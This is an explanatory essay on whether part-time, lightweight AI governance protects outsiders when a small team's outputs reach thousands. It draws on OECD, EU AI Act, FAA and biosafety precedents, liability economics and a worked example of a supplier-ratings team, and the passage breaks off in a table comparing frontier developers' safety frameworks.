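# Whether lightweight AI governance is enough for small organisations that affect many others

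## What a small-team AI governance programme is, and what downstream impact means

An organisation's AI governance consists of the rules, roles, checks and records by which it decides how to build, use and release artificial intelligence. Large companies give this work to compliance officers, risk departments and internal auditors. Many organisations have too few people for that, yet some of them produce models, software, datasets, rankings or advice that thousands of others depend on. The question is whether a programme run by a few people can protect thousands of outsiders.

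Here, a *small team* is an organisation or self-governing unit with too few people to staff a separate compliance, risk or audit function. A *lightweight programme* is a governance programme that existing staff can run part-time, without specialist departments. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that an existing leader usually takes charge of AI along with risk management, compliance and ethics, while other staff add AI duties to their current jobs.

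### The parts of a lightweight programme

No standard defines what a small-team AI governance programme must contain, but the published advice for small organisations overlaps a good deal. The usual parts are a named owner, an inventory of AI uses, a use policy, risk tiers, a review before release, logs, an incident procedure and a review date.

The owner is someone with the authority to approve or stop a use of AI. The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* recommends starting with one senior leader for all AI use and later making a specific person accountable for each system. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a proposed framework for small and medium-sized companies, calls for both a business owner and a technical owner for every agent. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as searching records or sending messages.

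The inventory lists each AI system and what the team does with it, including systems the team bought and AI features inside other software. The team can't check a use that isn't listed, and unlisted use is common. CSET cites a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn report in which 75 percent of employees already used AI at work, and 78 percent of that use had no explicit clearance or guidance from the employer. For AI agents, the inventory also needs to show what each one can log in to. *Who Governs the Machine* (2026), a paper on the digital identities of AI systems, names four starting points for governance: an inventory, an owner, a credential policy and an audit trail.

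A use policy sets out which tasks staff may give to AI, which data they may send to an outside provider, and which decisions a person must make. Risk tiers direct the team's limited attention to the uses that could do the most harm. The tiers must apply to uses rather than tools because the same product may draft marketing emails and assess job applicants, to take an example from the Australian guidance. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) suggests a short questionnaire for every new system and a deeper assessment for any that shows signs of high risk. *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI* (van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet, 2026) describes a highly regulated organisation that used three tiers. A committee examined high-risk projects, medium-risk projects went ahead on platforms with built-in controls, and teams with low-risk projects proceeded on their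 own with approved tools.

Review before release is the team's last chance to catch a mistake before it affects anyone else. CSET advises testing under realistic and stressed conditions and then releasing in stages, so that an unforeseen fault affects only a few users at first. In a small team, the reviewer may well have helped build what they are reviewing. CSET considers independent review boards infeasible for small and medium-sized enterprises and suggests outside partners as a partial substitute.

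Logs record inputs, outputs and human decisions, so a team can trace a faulty output to its cause and find other outputs with the same fault. The incident procedure sets out in advance who investigates, who can pause or withdraw a system, and who tells the people affected. The Australian guidance adds a channel through which outsiders can report problems and challenge decisions. Finally, on the review date the team must reassess uses it has already approved, because a trial that affected ten people last spring may now affect thousands.

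None of this requires much documentation. Koch and Wellbrock propose a one-page charter for each agent, stating its purpose, users, data sources, permitted and forbidden actions, owner, measures of success and shutdown procedure. During part of their ninety-day plan for a first agent, the agent runs in "shadow mode", working through real or realistic cases alongside staff without affecting anyone outside the organisation.

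These lists rest on judgement more than on measured results. Koch and Wellbrock say their conceptual framework still needs validation, for example through case studies. The Australian Government wrote its starter practices for low-risk and early uses, and it directs organisations with high-risk uses to fuller guidance. CSET tells small organisations to keep their projects narrow and to limit what a system can reach and do. The standard light programme is therefore based on the assumption that the stakes are low or that the team can keep them low, which is in doubt for a small team with thousands of dependants.

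### When the models become more capable

The label "frontier-ready" has no settled definition, although some related terms do. *Frontier AI Governance*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, uses its title phrase for the challenge of governing the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. The companies that build such systems publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have done so, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A small team more often builds on a frontier model than trains one, so "frontier-ready" here means that a programme stays adequate when the team adopts or releases more capable or more autonomous models.

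An unchanged governance programme can become inadequate when the system it covers changes. Suppose a team uses a model to draft letters, and a colleague reads each draft before it goes out. If the next version of the product looks up customer records and sends the letters itself, reading drafts no longer covers what the system does.

Koch and Wellbrock address this problem with a ladder of autonomy that runs from level 0, no AI automation, to level 5, full autonomy with minimal human intervention. They recommend levels 2 to 4 for smaller companies. At level 2 the AI prepares decisions for people, and at level 4 it handles standard cases under supervision and escalates the rest. They argue that autonomy should rise only when controls become stronger. Moving from drafting to using tools requires better control of identity and permissions. Then moving from human approval of each action to automatic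 handling of standard cases requires better monitoring, sampling, incident handling and rollback.

Human review can also become less effective as models improve, even if the process looks the same, because reviewers may stop looking for errors as they become rarer. Koch and Wellbrock point out that when staff almost never override an agent, the agent may be excellent or the staff may be trusting it too much, and that the team can only find out which by auditing a sample of the agent's outputs.

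### Downstream impact

*Downstream impact* is the effect of an organisation's AI outputs on people and organisations outside it. It has four dimensions:

- *Reach*: how many outside people or organisations rely on one output.
- *Severity*: how badly an error would hurt each of them.
- *Reversibility*: how far anyone could undo the harm afterwards.
- *Ease of switching or checking*: whether users could turn to another source, or test the output for themselves.

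Official schemes use similar dimensions under slightly different names. The OECD's "severity" covers three of the four dimensions: scale (how grave the impact is), scope (how many it reaches) and "irremediable character". Keeping the dimensions separate is useful because a team can often change one without changing another. For example, publishing to a few clients first lowers reach, but it does not make bad medical advice less harmful to a patient who follows it.

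The EU AI Act's *Article 7* lists what the European Commission must weigh before it adds a use to the Act's high-risk list. The criteria include how widely people use the system, how severe the harm could be and how many people it could affect, whether those affected can reasonably opt out, and how easily the outcome could be corrected or reversed. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a scored assessment for automated decisions, also takes into account how long a decision lasts and whether it is reversible. The score places a project at one of four impact levels, which determines the safeguards it needs.

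Correcting an output does not necessarily reverse its consequences. A team can fix a wrong database entry within minutes, but a customer who cancelled a contract because of that entry may have already signed with someone else. The OECD gives the example of a government welfare system whose biased recommendations lead to thousands of families having their financial aid cancelled. Even if the payments were restored, the families would still have gone months without them.

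Being able to switch providers or check an output protects its user, who is not always the person it harms. A bank can compare two credit-score providers, but an applicant with a wrong score cannot choose the provider and may never see the score. When an output has high reach, an error in it leads many organisations to make the same mistake at about the same time. Their agreement is not evidence that the output is right, because they all rely on it.

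The four dimensions of downstream impact describe what follows if an output is wrong. Likelihood, meaning how often outputs are wrong, is separate from all four. The OECD expects developers to consider and monitor both the rare but very severe risks they face and the common but milder ones.

### Three kinds of organisation

The OECD groups enterprises by their place in the supply chain: suppliers of inputs such as data, code and evaluation metrics; builders and operators of AI systems; and businesses that use AI in their own products and services. Asking what leaves the organisation and whether the team can get it back is more useful for tracing harm to outsiders.

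Some small teams release models or datasets. Once others have downloaded a copy, the team can publish a warning or a corrected version but cannot make anyone act on it. Other teams maintain tools that people build on, such as a software library or a test suite for AI models. Updates can spread a fault in these tools to products whose makers have never heard of the team, but they can also spread the fix. Others publish findings or advice, such as ratings, rankings, research summaries or recommendations. People who rely on this work base decisions on its errors, and the team may not know who they are. Many organisations do more than one of these.

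The OECD's guidance expects small and medium-sized enterprises to carry out due diligence like everyone else, with effort proportionate to their size, their involvement in the harm and its severity. For most firms, these factors call for roughly the same level of effort. When a small team has a large downstream impact, its size would justify less effort but the severity of the harm would justify more, and the guidance gives no formula for weighing the two.

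### Having a programme, obeying the law and being sufficient

AI governance in an organisation can be judged by three standards, which people often treat as one. An organisation *has a programme* when the roles, rules and records exist. It *complies with the law* when it meets its legal duties. Its programme is *sufficient* when evidence shows that the programme keeps the risk to others below a level stated in advance.

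An AI governance programme can have thorough documents and committees and still leave actual practice ungoverned. Van der Meulen and colleagues interviewed seventeen leaders at a global financial firm, which they call FinCo, about its response to generative AI. FinCo wrote principles, set up review committees and built a secure internal platform. Its general policy took close to a year, involved hundreds of stakeholders and was out of date by the time it was finished. One low-risk prototype that used no sensitive data waited six months for approval. Frustrated staff went back to unapproved tools, and the use of such tools became more widespread than before. FinCo is not a small team, so the case does not show that a light programme would have done better. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) raises the same concern about the risk management framework of the US standards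 agency NIST, and examines when work under a framework governs anything and when it only looks like governance. Its test used language models to play four organisational roles in a consumer-lending setting, so it can identify possible weak points but not show how often real firms have them.

Legal compliance is a separate matter, partly because the law may require little of a given team, or nothing yet. The EU AI Act's rules for the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, for instance, do not apply until 2 December 2027. Legal standards for internal programmes may also allow for an organisation's size. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2024), which guides courts in sentencing convicted organisations, calls for the same commitment from small organisations as from large ones but accepts less formality and fewer resources. For example, managers may train employees in informal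 staff meetings and monitor them by walking around. However, that rule concerns crimes for which the organisation would be liable, and most AI errors that hurt outsiders are not crimes.

The questions in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) come closer to testing sufficiency. Prosecutors ask whether a company's programme is well designed, has adequate resources and power, and works in practice. Even a programme that works may be insufficient in the sense used here, because whether it "works" depends on the standard used to judge it. Van der Meulen and colleagues define minimum viable governance as the least governance that manages risk effectively while leaving room for opportunity. They set its floor at the point where the *organisation* faces unacceptable risk. A small team can stay above that floor while its users bear most of the losses.

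### A running example

A hypothetical team of eight uses AI to publish 10,000 supplier risk ratings a year. Up to 2,000 client organisations rely on each rating when they decide which companies to buy from, so this is the kind of team whose findings others act on.

Supplier comparison is an ordinary task, which Koch and Wellbrock list among the medium-complexity jobs that suit an agent in a small company. In their setting, the firm's own buyer reads the comparison and the firm bears the consequences of a mistake. Here the same work goes out to as many as 2,000 buyers, so reach is high. The severity of a bad rating ranges from a little lost time to the loss of a client's only source of a vital part. The team can correct a rating quickly, but it cannot undo orders that clients have already placed or cancelled. A large client may be able to check a supplier's accounts, while a small one probably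 subscribed because it could not.

A *serious error* is a released output that would materially harm someone who relied on it, such as a reassuring rating for a supplier that is about to fail. The opposite mistake, an alarming rating for a sound supplier, can drive away that supplier's customers. Downstream impact includes this loss, even though the supplier did not rely on the rating and may not know it exists.

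Suppose the eight-person team has all the usual parts of a lightweight programme and breaks no law. People disagree about whether this is enough. Some think it is, provided the team applies a few well-chosen controls every time. Others think the amount of governance should depend on the harm a wrong rating could do, regardless of the team's size. A third group thinks eight colleagues cannot reliably judge their own work, so someone who neither produced the ratings nor answers to those who did must test them.

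## The case that a lightweight programme is enough

The best argument for a lightweight programme is that it would protect outsiders better than a copy of a large company's governance. Its defenders say that a small team that copied the larger programme would spend a great deal and keep up only part of it, but could follow a few controls every time. They give three reasons: compliance has fixed costs that weigh most on small organisations, attention is scarce, and a small team can see its whole operation and change it quickly.

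### Fixed costs

Much governance work takes about the same effort whatever the organisation's size. Someone must read the law, decide which parts apply, write the policy and set up the logs, and a small team has fewer people to share that work than a company with a thousand employees. Młodawski and Wolniak's *Lightweight AI Governance (LAIG) Framework for SMEs* cites a European Commission estimate that a 50-person start-up would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in its first year on complying with the EU AI Act for a single AI system, or roughly €4,300 to €6,400 per employee. For the eight-person ratings team, the same total would be at least €27,000 per employee. The estimate is a forecast from 2021, three years before the EU adopted the Act.

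The closest thing to measured costs comes from the GDPR, the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, compared companies whose industries sold a lot to European consumers with companies whose industries sold little, before and after that date. Their main sample covered 276,638 patent-holding companies in 31 countries outside the EU. Among technology firms, greater exposure to European consumers went with a 2.1 percent fall in profits and no change in sales, which suggests that the law raised costs rather than driving customers away. Non-recurring expenses rose by more than a fifth and wage bills by about a tenth, while ordinary operating expenses barely moved. The effect on profits had faded by the year after enforcement began, roughly as one would expect if firms paid most of the cost once, for new systems and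 procedures.

The premise that small firms suffered more under the GDPR has some support, though less than its popularity suggests. When Frey and Presidente measured size by number of employees, the estimated loss was about two percentage points larger for small firms. When they used total assets, only small firms had a statistically significant loss, and when they used sales, there was no difference. They advise caution because their database over-represents large and productive companies, and because they counted any firm below the national average as small, so a "small" firm could still be far bigger than a team of eight. They also do not claim to have proved that the GDPR caused the losses.

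Fixed costs explain why eight people can't pay for a large company's programme out of their own budget, but they don't show that outsiders are safe without one. A heavy programme that is expensive per employee may still be cheap per person protected. Spread over the ratings team's 2,000 clients, the Commission's higher figure comes to about €160 each.

### Scarce attention

If one of the eight team members spends a day filling in forms, the team has one less day to check ratings. Defenders of a lightweight programme infer that every control must be worth the time it takes, because people who face forty required steps will skim some and skip others, and those may not be the least important ones.

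*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) provides the best evidence on how this works inside a small AI company. Jarvers was a researcher and the AI governance officer at a start-up that makes training and support software for industrial sites, with about ten people in development and related roles. In November 2025, eight of them met for 90 minutes, the most time the company's leaders thought they could spare, to work through 14 requirements drawn from the EU AI Act. The company's products did not count as high-risk under the Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare.

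The participants placed their plan for each requirement on a chart of impact against effort. Logging scored high on impact. The developers already wanted a way to trace the errors that customers reported, because customers' descriptions were often incomplete, and one open-source tool let them do this and meet the logging requirement. Technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management fell in the corner labelled "Money Pit", which meant high effort and low impact. Developers said the documentation had "negligible" benefit beyond compliance. The Act provides for a simplified version for small firms, but the template had not appeared eighteen months after enactment, and the team did not know whether to write the full version or wait.

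Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that developers take care over requirements that help users or their own work, and risk treating the rest as box-ticking. This fits the defenders' argument, because a long programme contains many items that staff regard as paperwork for auditors and will complete with little care. Larger firms have this problem too. Van der Meulen and colleagues found that employees at FinCo, the financial firm with the six-month approval queue, needed sign-off from both the legal team and a review committee just to open an internal chatbot that the firm had built for safe experimentation.

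For these reasons, people are more likely to keep following a short list of controls during a busy week. The list must still contain the right controls, and finding out whether a few simple ones prevent serious failures requires experiments rather than staff surveys.

### What a small team can see

CSET lists four advantages of being small. Relationships with employees and customers are more personal, so the organisation can gather their views more easily (*direct engagement*). Leaders can see more of what happens, which helps them spot a harmful effect of AI and respond (*situational awareness*). The people who run a system are close to the people it affects, so feedback leads to improvements sooner (*responsiveness*). And a small organisation can change how it works more easily (*adaptability*).

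When a client phones the ratings team to ask why a supplier's score has jumped, the person who answers may have written the AI's instructions, knows which data source changed last week, and can stop publication that afternoon. In a large company, the same complaint might pass through customer service, a product manager and a risk committee before reaching anyone who could act on it.

CSET, however, is contrasting small firms with large organisations that have huge customer bases as well as many employees. Direct engagement and responsiveness depend on having few customers, but the ratings team has 2,000 client organisations. The team can see its whole production process but very little of what happens after a rating goes out. The suppliers it rates aren't customers, and most will never phone.

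CSET's advice to small enterprises addresses this difficulty by keeping the consequences of AI small. An organisation that finds it isn't ready should wait, and CSET points to early research in which small businesses gained by adopting AI after others had. Those that go ahead should generally start with hosted services, where the provider develops, runs and maintains the model, although a firm that needs more control over its data may have reason to run its own. CSET recommends tight limits on what a system can access and do. Within those limits, AI should write first drafts and do repetitive chores, but never have sole authority over a decision. The firm should also run its own tests instead of trusting the provider's claims.

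The ratings team could follow nearly all of this. It could let a hosted model read company accounts and draft scores but not publish them, and it could try a new scoring method on twenty clients before using it for everyone. These steps would prevent many problems, but they would not reduce the number of people who depend on a finished rating, which is much harder to limit than what the AI does. A tightly restricted system can still produce a wrong score, and once a colleague has approved it, up to 2,000 buyers may act on it.

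### Two designs for light governance

Two groups of researchers have tried to turn the general idea into a design. Van der Meulen and colleagues, at MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, call theirs minimum viable governance. Burnham, in *Balance AI innovation and risk with 'minimum viable governance'*, reduces it to a simple premise, that governance should be in proportion to risk and part of how people already work. It has four design features:

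- *Structurally agile*: the organisation can add, change or retire a control as conditions change. The regulated organisation that sorted its projects into three risk tiers also had a compulsory "look back", in which it returned to approved projects to see whether their risk had grown.
- *Trustworthy by design*: the controls sit inside the tools. A healthcare organisation put a layer of software in front of its language models that logs every exchange, checks outputs for invented content and filters out breaches of policy.
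- *Integrated end-to-end*: legal, risk, purchasing and technical staff work as one system and not through separate reviews. One financial firm placed a risk officer in a project team from its first day, and the team later passed a full audit with no findings.
- *Opportunity-sensitive*: delay counts as a cost. Organisations are to track how long decisions take alongside how many incidents occur.

A small team gets some of this with little effort. It has no separate legal and purchasing departments to coordinate, and a control inside the software keeps working when everyone is busy. Opportunity-sensitivity is more awkward for a team like the ratings publisher, because it loses money when it delays a rating, while its clients and the supplier bear most of the loss from a wrong one. A team that weighs delay only against its own losses from incidents will tend to release too early.

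No one has tested whether the design prevents errors from reaching outsiders. Its four features come from case studies such as the one of FinCo, and MIT CISR describes a related project as a study of two Fortune 500 companies. The only performance figures are for an older idea, minimum viable policy, which replaces detailed rules with a few basic principles. Organisations that did this well halved the time they took over complex decisions, and their teams found new opportunities at three times the rate of their peers, but the figures don't count errors that reached outsiders.

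The other design, LAIG, is for small European firms that write software. Młodawski and Wolniak interviewed five Polish start-ups with ten to sixty staff and compared what the firms could sustain with the documents the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. LAIG has no numbered tiers of its own. A firm lists its AI systems, classifies each as low, medium or high risk, and keeps monitoring the low- and medium-risk systems in case one moves to a higher class.

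For each system, a developer fills in a short form about its purpose, data and users. A script turns the answers into prompts linked to specific clauses of the Act. A language model then drafts the documentation and flags uncertain passages, and a human expert corrects and approves the text. An automated job assembles the technical file and blocks the release if any required item is blank or any flag remains. The team keeps all of this alongside its code, so nobody has to open a separate compliance system.

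The automatic block is LAIG's best feature, because no one can forget to apply it on the day before a deadline. But it only checks whether the documents are complete, so a ratings model that draws on a bad data source would pass if someone had described the source. Młodawski and Wolniak recognise this danger and warn that teams may treat templates and checklists as a formality.

LAIG is also untested. Its worked example is FinPay, a fictional forty-person credit-scoring company that produces a seventeen-page technical file and whose developers find the process natural. Trials in finance and health are still only planned. Młodawski and Wolniak consider LAIG best suited to low- and moderate-risk systems, and they say that a simplified approach alone may be insufficient for high-risk ones such as credit scoring. They therefore describe it as a stage on the way to full compliance. Of their examples,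 credit scoring is the closest to the ratings team's work.

### A precedent from aviation

Defenders of lightweight programmes have a better precedent in aviation, where mistakes can kill people. A safety management system is an organisation-wide routine for finding hazards, assessing their risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, first required airlines to have one in a 2015 rule. Its *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended the requirement to charter and air-tour operators. The extension affected almost 1,850 charter operators and more than 700 air-tour providers, according to the business aviation trade association (NBAA, 2024).

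Small operators' objections closely resembled the case for lightweight AI governance. Trade groups said that the FAA had designed the requirements for large airlines, and that small firms might need extra staff or contractors to meet them. Some commenters wanted to exclude air-tour companies with fewer than five employees. The FAA refused to exempt any operator for being small, reasoning that passengers expect a safe flight whether the operator employs one pilot or many.

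It did drop thirteen provisions for operators whose single pilot does everything, from refuelling and flight planning to the financial decisions that affect safety. Most of these provisions concern naming managers, confidential reporting by employees and communication within the organisation, which make no sense when the same person would file and receive a report. The lone pilot must still identify, assess and control hazards, and warn outside firms that could fix them.

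The exception is narrow. The FAA (2025) confirmed that a single-pilot operator with other employees must meet all the applicable requirements, so a team of eight would get no relief from an equivalent rule, though it could choose the form of its programme. The FAA illustrates this with an imaginary air-tour company that has two helicopters, four pilots and programme records that fit in a notebook. One pilot reports a new power line across a canyon on the usual route. The tour company calls the power company and learns that the line is half an inch thick and that nobody knows when it will have visibility markers. The tour company judges the risk unacceptable, changes the route, checks that flights keep to the new one, and gives every pilot a memo.

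The ratings team could copy this almost step for step. If a client reported that a score relied on accounts two years out of date, the team would find every other rating that used the same source, withdraw the doubtful ones, add a check on the age of accounts, and review a month later whether the check was working. None of these steps needs a department. The precedent therefore strongly supports lighter paperwork, but it supports having fewer functions much less strongly.

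Light governance is also safer in aviation than in publishing. The pilot is on board and shares the danger. A small aircraft carries few people, which limits the harm from a small operator's worst accident, while the harm from a widely used rating has no such limit. The FAA also checks compliance during routine surveillance, so someone outside the operation reads even a lone pilot's notebook.

The FAA was also more confident than its evidence justified. It identified 39 charter and air-tour accidents between 2015 and 2019, all with deaths or serious injuries, that it thought a safety management system could have mitigated. It did not quantify the benefits, and it called volunteer companies' reports of improvement anecdotal. One commenter complained that none of the accidents the FAA described showed that such a system would have saved a one-person operator.

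### Objections and replies

The Australian Government does not offer its starter practices for high-risk uses, which is a difficulty for defenders of a lightweight programme. It explains that AI works at speed and scale, so a biased hiring tool could reject hundreds of qualified candidates before anyone notices. A faulty rating method could mislead hundreds of buyers in the same way.

Defenders can reply that the Australian Government sorts organisations by what they do with AI and how mature their governance is, not by headcount, and that this sorting is part of the lightweight programme. One of the first steps is a screening process to flag any use that needs extra attention. For flagged uses, the guidance suggests considering third-party tests before deployment, after significant changes and at regular intervals. The team would then start with a lightweight programme and use the screening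 to decide when to add more.

This is a good reply, but it changes the claim. If the ratings team screened honestly, it would flag the ratings, and the basic practices would be enough for its marketing emails but not for its main product. Defenders can still say that the extra work fits into a part-time programme, since eight people can commission an annual test without employing a tester. But they have then accepted much of what supporters of outside checks want.

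A different objection is that if one person holds most of the knowledge, the programme depends on that person's health, memory and willingness to stay in the job. At the start-up that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied, AI governance before the workshop consisted mainly of what the governance officer knew and documents that colleagues rarely read. Yet the company held a certificate under ISO 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, which it could have shown to a client who asked for proof of good governance.

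Defenders answer that this weakness takes little effort to fix. The 90-minute workshop led to a twelve-month plan, and the company entered the tasks in the system it used for ordinary development work. When asked how governance should run in future, four participants wanted developers and the governance officer to decide on it and carry it out together, and two wanted to help carry it out. One participant wrote that governance now seemed less like "a necessary evil".

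The repair was partial, though, because final responsibility stayed with the officer and the developers did not learn to interpret the law. The published results cover only eight weeks at a single company that was better prepared than most. Jarvers was also evaluating his own work, although an outside co-facilitator and an independent senior researcher provided some check on that. The study shows that a small company can begin to share out its governance in an afternoon, but nobody yet knows whether the sharing lasts through a year of product deadlines.

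The last objection is about deadlines. Seven of the eight participants agreed that governance requirements compete with product quality for limited time and resources, even after a session that had shown them how governance could improve the product. A lightweight programme relies on people whose main job is something else, and when a release is late, governance is the task they can most easily put off.

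Defenders see this competition as the reason to keep the programme light, since a heavier one would increase it. They would add that a team can avoid much of the conflict by choosing controls that also serve the product, as the start-up did with logging, and by using time already in the calendar. The workshop took place during a two-day strategy session that the company had already planned.

That works where the control makes the product better, but poorly where the benefit goes to someone who neither builds the product nor pays for it. A supplier contesting an unfairly bad rating would need a record of how the team reached it. Clients have little reason to pay for that record, and developers would probably put it in the Money Pit. The team will keep such records through a busy month only if its owner is willing to hold back ratings that lack them, or if the software blocks those ratings.

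## The case that governance should match consequences, not headcount

Those who think governance should match consequences start from everyone who relies on the team's work, whereas defenders of a lightweight programme start from what eight people can keep up. When a rating is wrong, clients and suppliers bear nearly all of the loss, so the protection they need does not depend on the size of the team. The total loss also grows with every client who acts on the rating, but the team's capacity to check does not, because eight people have the same working hours whether twenty clients read a rating or 2,000 do.

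Income can make up some of the difference, because a publisher that charges each client can spend part of the fees on more reviewers. But a team that gives away a dataset or a software library may gain thousands of users without gaining any more time for checking.

### Expected harm

Five quantities determine how much harm a team's serious errors do in an average year:

expected harm = *N* × *p* × (1 − *d*) × *R* × *s*

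- *N* is the number of outputs the team produces in a year.
- *p* is the share of outputs that would be serious errors if the team released them unchecked.
- *d* is the share of those errors that the team catches before release.
- *R* is reach, the number of users who rely on each output.
- *s* is the average loss to each user who relies on a wrong output.

Suppose 0.2 percent of the ratings team's 10,000 ratings would be serious errors, and its review catches 80 percent of them. The reviewers then face 20 bad ratings a year, stop 16 and miss four. If one client relied on each rating, the four errors would affect four clients. With 2,000 clients relying on each, the same four errors lead to 8,000 cases of a client relying on a wrong rating. (The same client may rely on all four, so this counts cases rather than firms.)

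The team itself is the same in both situations. To bring 8,000 cases back down to four by review alone, it would have to catch 99.99 percent of its serious errors, which at 20 bad ratings a year means missing only one every 500 years.

A check is worth more when it protects more people, so the case for more checking does not depend on keeping the total at four. A critic could object to that target, since each client faces the same four wrong ratings a year however many others subscribe, and the benefits of the ratings also grow with reach. But suppose each wrong rating costs each client who receives it €1,000, and an extra check costing €30,000 a year would halve the number of errors released. With one client per rating, the check would save clients €2,000 a year, far less than it costs. With 2,000 clients per rating, it would save them €4 million. Defenders of light governance emphasise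 the fixed costs of compliance, but the cost of checking a widely used output is also roughly fixed, while the benefit grows with the number of people who rely on it.

The formula gives an average, which can hide a bad year. If one faulty data source corrupts forty ratings at once, the team might release no serious errors for nine years and forty in the tenth, and still average four a year. *R* includes only those who rely on the output, so a team would have to add the losses of wrongly rated suppliers separately.

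### Other ways to reduce the harm

The factors multiply, so halving any one of them halves the expected harm. The ratings team can therefore make up for imperfect review by reducing other factors. The catch rates below are hypothetical, like the rest of the example.

| Change in practice | Serious errors released a year | Client cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8,000 |
| Review catches 90% of errors instead of 80% | 2 | 4,000 |
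| Each rating goes to 100 clients first, and three-quarters of errors come to light before the others see it | 4 | 2,300 |
| Clients' own checks catch 90% of the errors that reach them | 4 | 800 |
| All three changes | 2 | 115 |
| Review alone catches 99.99% | 0.002 | 4 |

Large developers also release in stages. METR quotes a Microsoft policy under which the company may first share a model that has novel or advanced capabilities with defined groups of trusted users. How much a staged release would help the ratings team depends largely on how quickly people can spot errors. If the AI has confused two companies with similar names, one of the first hundred clients may notice within days. But a reassuring rating for a supplier that is about to fail will look correct until the supplier fails, and by then all 2,000 clients may have it.

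Clients' checks reduce 8,000 cases to 800 only if they catch 90 percent of the errors that the team missed, which are probably harder to spot than the ones it caught. A client that consults the same out-of-date accounts as the team will reach the same wrong answer. The checks help more when clients use different evidence, such as a supplier's recent delivery record, and when the team publishes its sources. The Canadian AI developer Cohere takes a similar approach, according to a passage that METR quotes. Its customers may run further tests before they launch a product built on its models, and Cohere helps them do so.

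The team can also reduce *s* by warning clients never to drop their only source of a part because of a rating, or reduce *N* by declining to rate suppliers it has little data on. Eight people could do all of this, so a small programme can match governance to consequences, provided the team starts from the harm it must prevent and adds measures until the estimate is low enough. With all three changes in the table, the example still has 115 cases, almost thirty times as many as when each rating had one reader.

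### Liability when the harm exceeds a firm's assets

A team that had to pay for all the losses it caused might need no special rules, because it would choose sensible precautions for its own sake. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) explained why this incentive fails for firms with few assets. An injurer with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, since it can't pay more than it has. An electric utility worth a hundred million dollars might likewise build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Limited assets distort both whether a firm takes up a risky activity and how much care it then takes.

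In Shavell's model, a firm chooses a level of care that costs it *x*. An accident would cause a loss of *L*, and more care lowers its probability, *q*(*x*). The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *q*(*x*)*L*, the cost of care plus the expected loss. A firm with assets *y* smaller than *L* can lose only *y*. If it is risk-neutral, it minimises *x* + *q*(*x*)*y* and so takes too little care.

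For the ratings team, a serious error that costs 2,000 clients €1,000 each does €2 million of damage. Suppose the team has €200,000, and a €30,000 precaution would lower the chance of such an error by five percentage points. The precaution is worth €100,000 to the clients but only €10,000 to the team, so a team that thought only about liability would skip it. A publisher that misled its clients would also lose subscribers, which the model leaves out. But it could not lose more than the business is worth, so fear of losing subscribers narrows the gap without necessarily closing it.

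How much care a firm with few assets takes depends partly on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays whenever it causes harm, and Shavell shows that one with few enough assets will take no care at all. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes due care pays nothing. Avoiding liability entirely is a stronger incentive than making it less likely, so firms start to take proper care at a lower level of assets, although the poorest still don't. A negligence rule only works this well if firms and courts know what due care is, and no settled standard exists for a small team's AI governance.

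Insurance has a similar weakness. If the firm with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of its premium would pay for losses it would never have borne, so it might reasonably buy less cover or none. When firms do buy insurance, Shavell finds that the effect on care depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer could verify that the ratings software blocks any rating without a reviewer's approval, and could lower the premium for it. It would struggle to verify how carefully the reviewer reads, so insurance may make the team less careful about that.

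Liability gives the weakest incentive to avoid harm to firms whose assets are small compared with the harm they could do. A small team whose work affects many people is likely to be such a firm, which is an argument against exempting organisations from rules just because they are small.

### Safeguards set by hazard

Laboratories that handle microbes already choose their safeguards by hazard. US health agencies define four biosafety levels in their laboratory safety manual. Level 1 covers microbes not known to cause disease in healthy adults and requires little beyond good basic practice. Work that could release the tuberculosis bacterium into the air generally requires level 3, with controlled access and air that flows inwards. Ebola virus is handled at level 4, where researchers wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through sealed cabinets. The level depends on the organism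 and what the researchers do with it, not on how many people work in the laboratory.

Nuclear regulators use a "graded approach", which the International Atomic Energy Agency defines as making controls as strict as the likelihood and possible consequences of losing control require, as far as practicable. The US Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories by whether an accident could have significant consequences beyond the site, elsewhere on the site, or only close by. An accident at a small research reactor could do less damage than one at a power station, so the research reactor can have lighter controls.

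Under both systems, an organisation that can't afford the safeguards also can't do the work that requires them. A university department without a level 4 laboratory leaves the work to one of the few laboratories that have the facilities, or studies a less dangerous organism. It doesn't get simplified safeguards because it is small. By the same reasoning, the ratings team could decline to rate the only manufacturer of a medical part, because a mistake might endanger patients.

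The comparison with AI is weaker on two points. Biologists usually know a lot about an organism's hazards before they start work, whereas a dataset's reach may become clear only after publication. A laboratory can also contain a microbe, but nobody can contain a model once others have downloaded it. Even so, AI companies have borrowed the idea. Anthropic loosely modelled the safety levels in its first policy on the biosafety levels, and it writes on the page for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that risk governance should be "proportional".

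### What a small frontier developer would have to do

If safeguards should depend on how much harm a model could do, a company with fifty employees that trains a dangerous model owes outsiders the same protection as one with fifty thousand. Published safety frameworks give some idea of what this would involve. In December 2025, METR compared the frameworks of twelve developers, including Magic, a start-up that trains coding models, and found nine common elements.

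| Element | Frameworks that have it (of 12) | Magic |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Yes |
| Protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft | 11 | Yes |
| Safeguards against misuse of released models | 12 | Yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | No |
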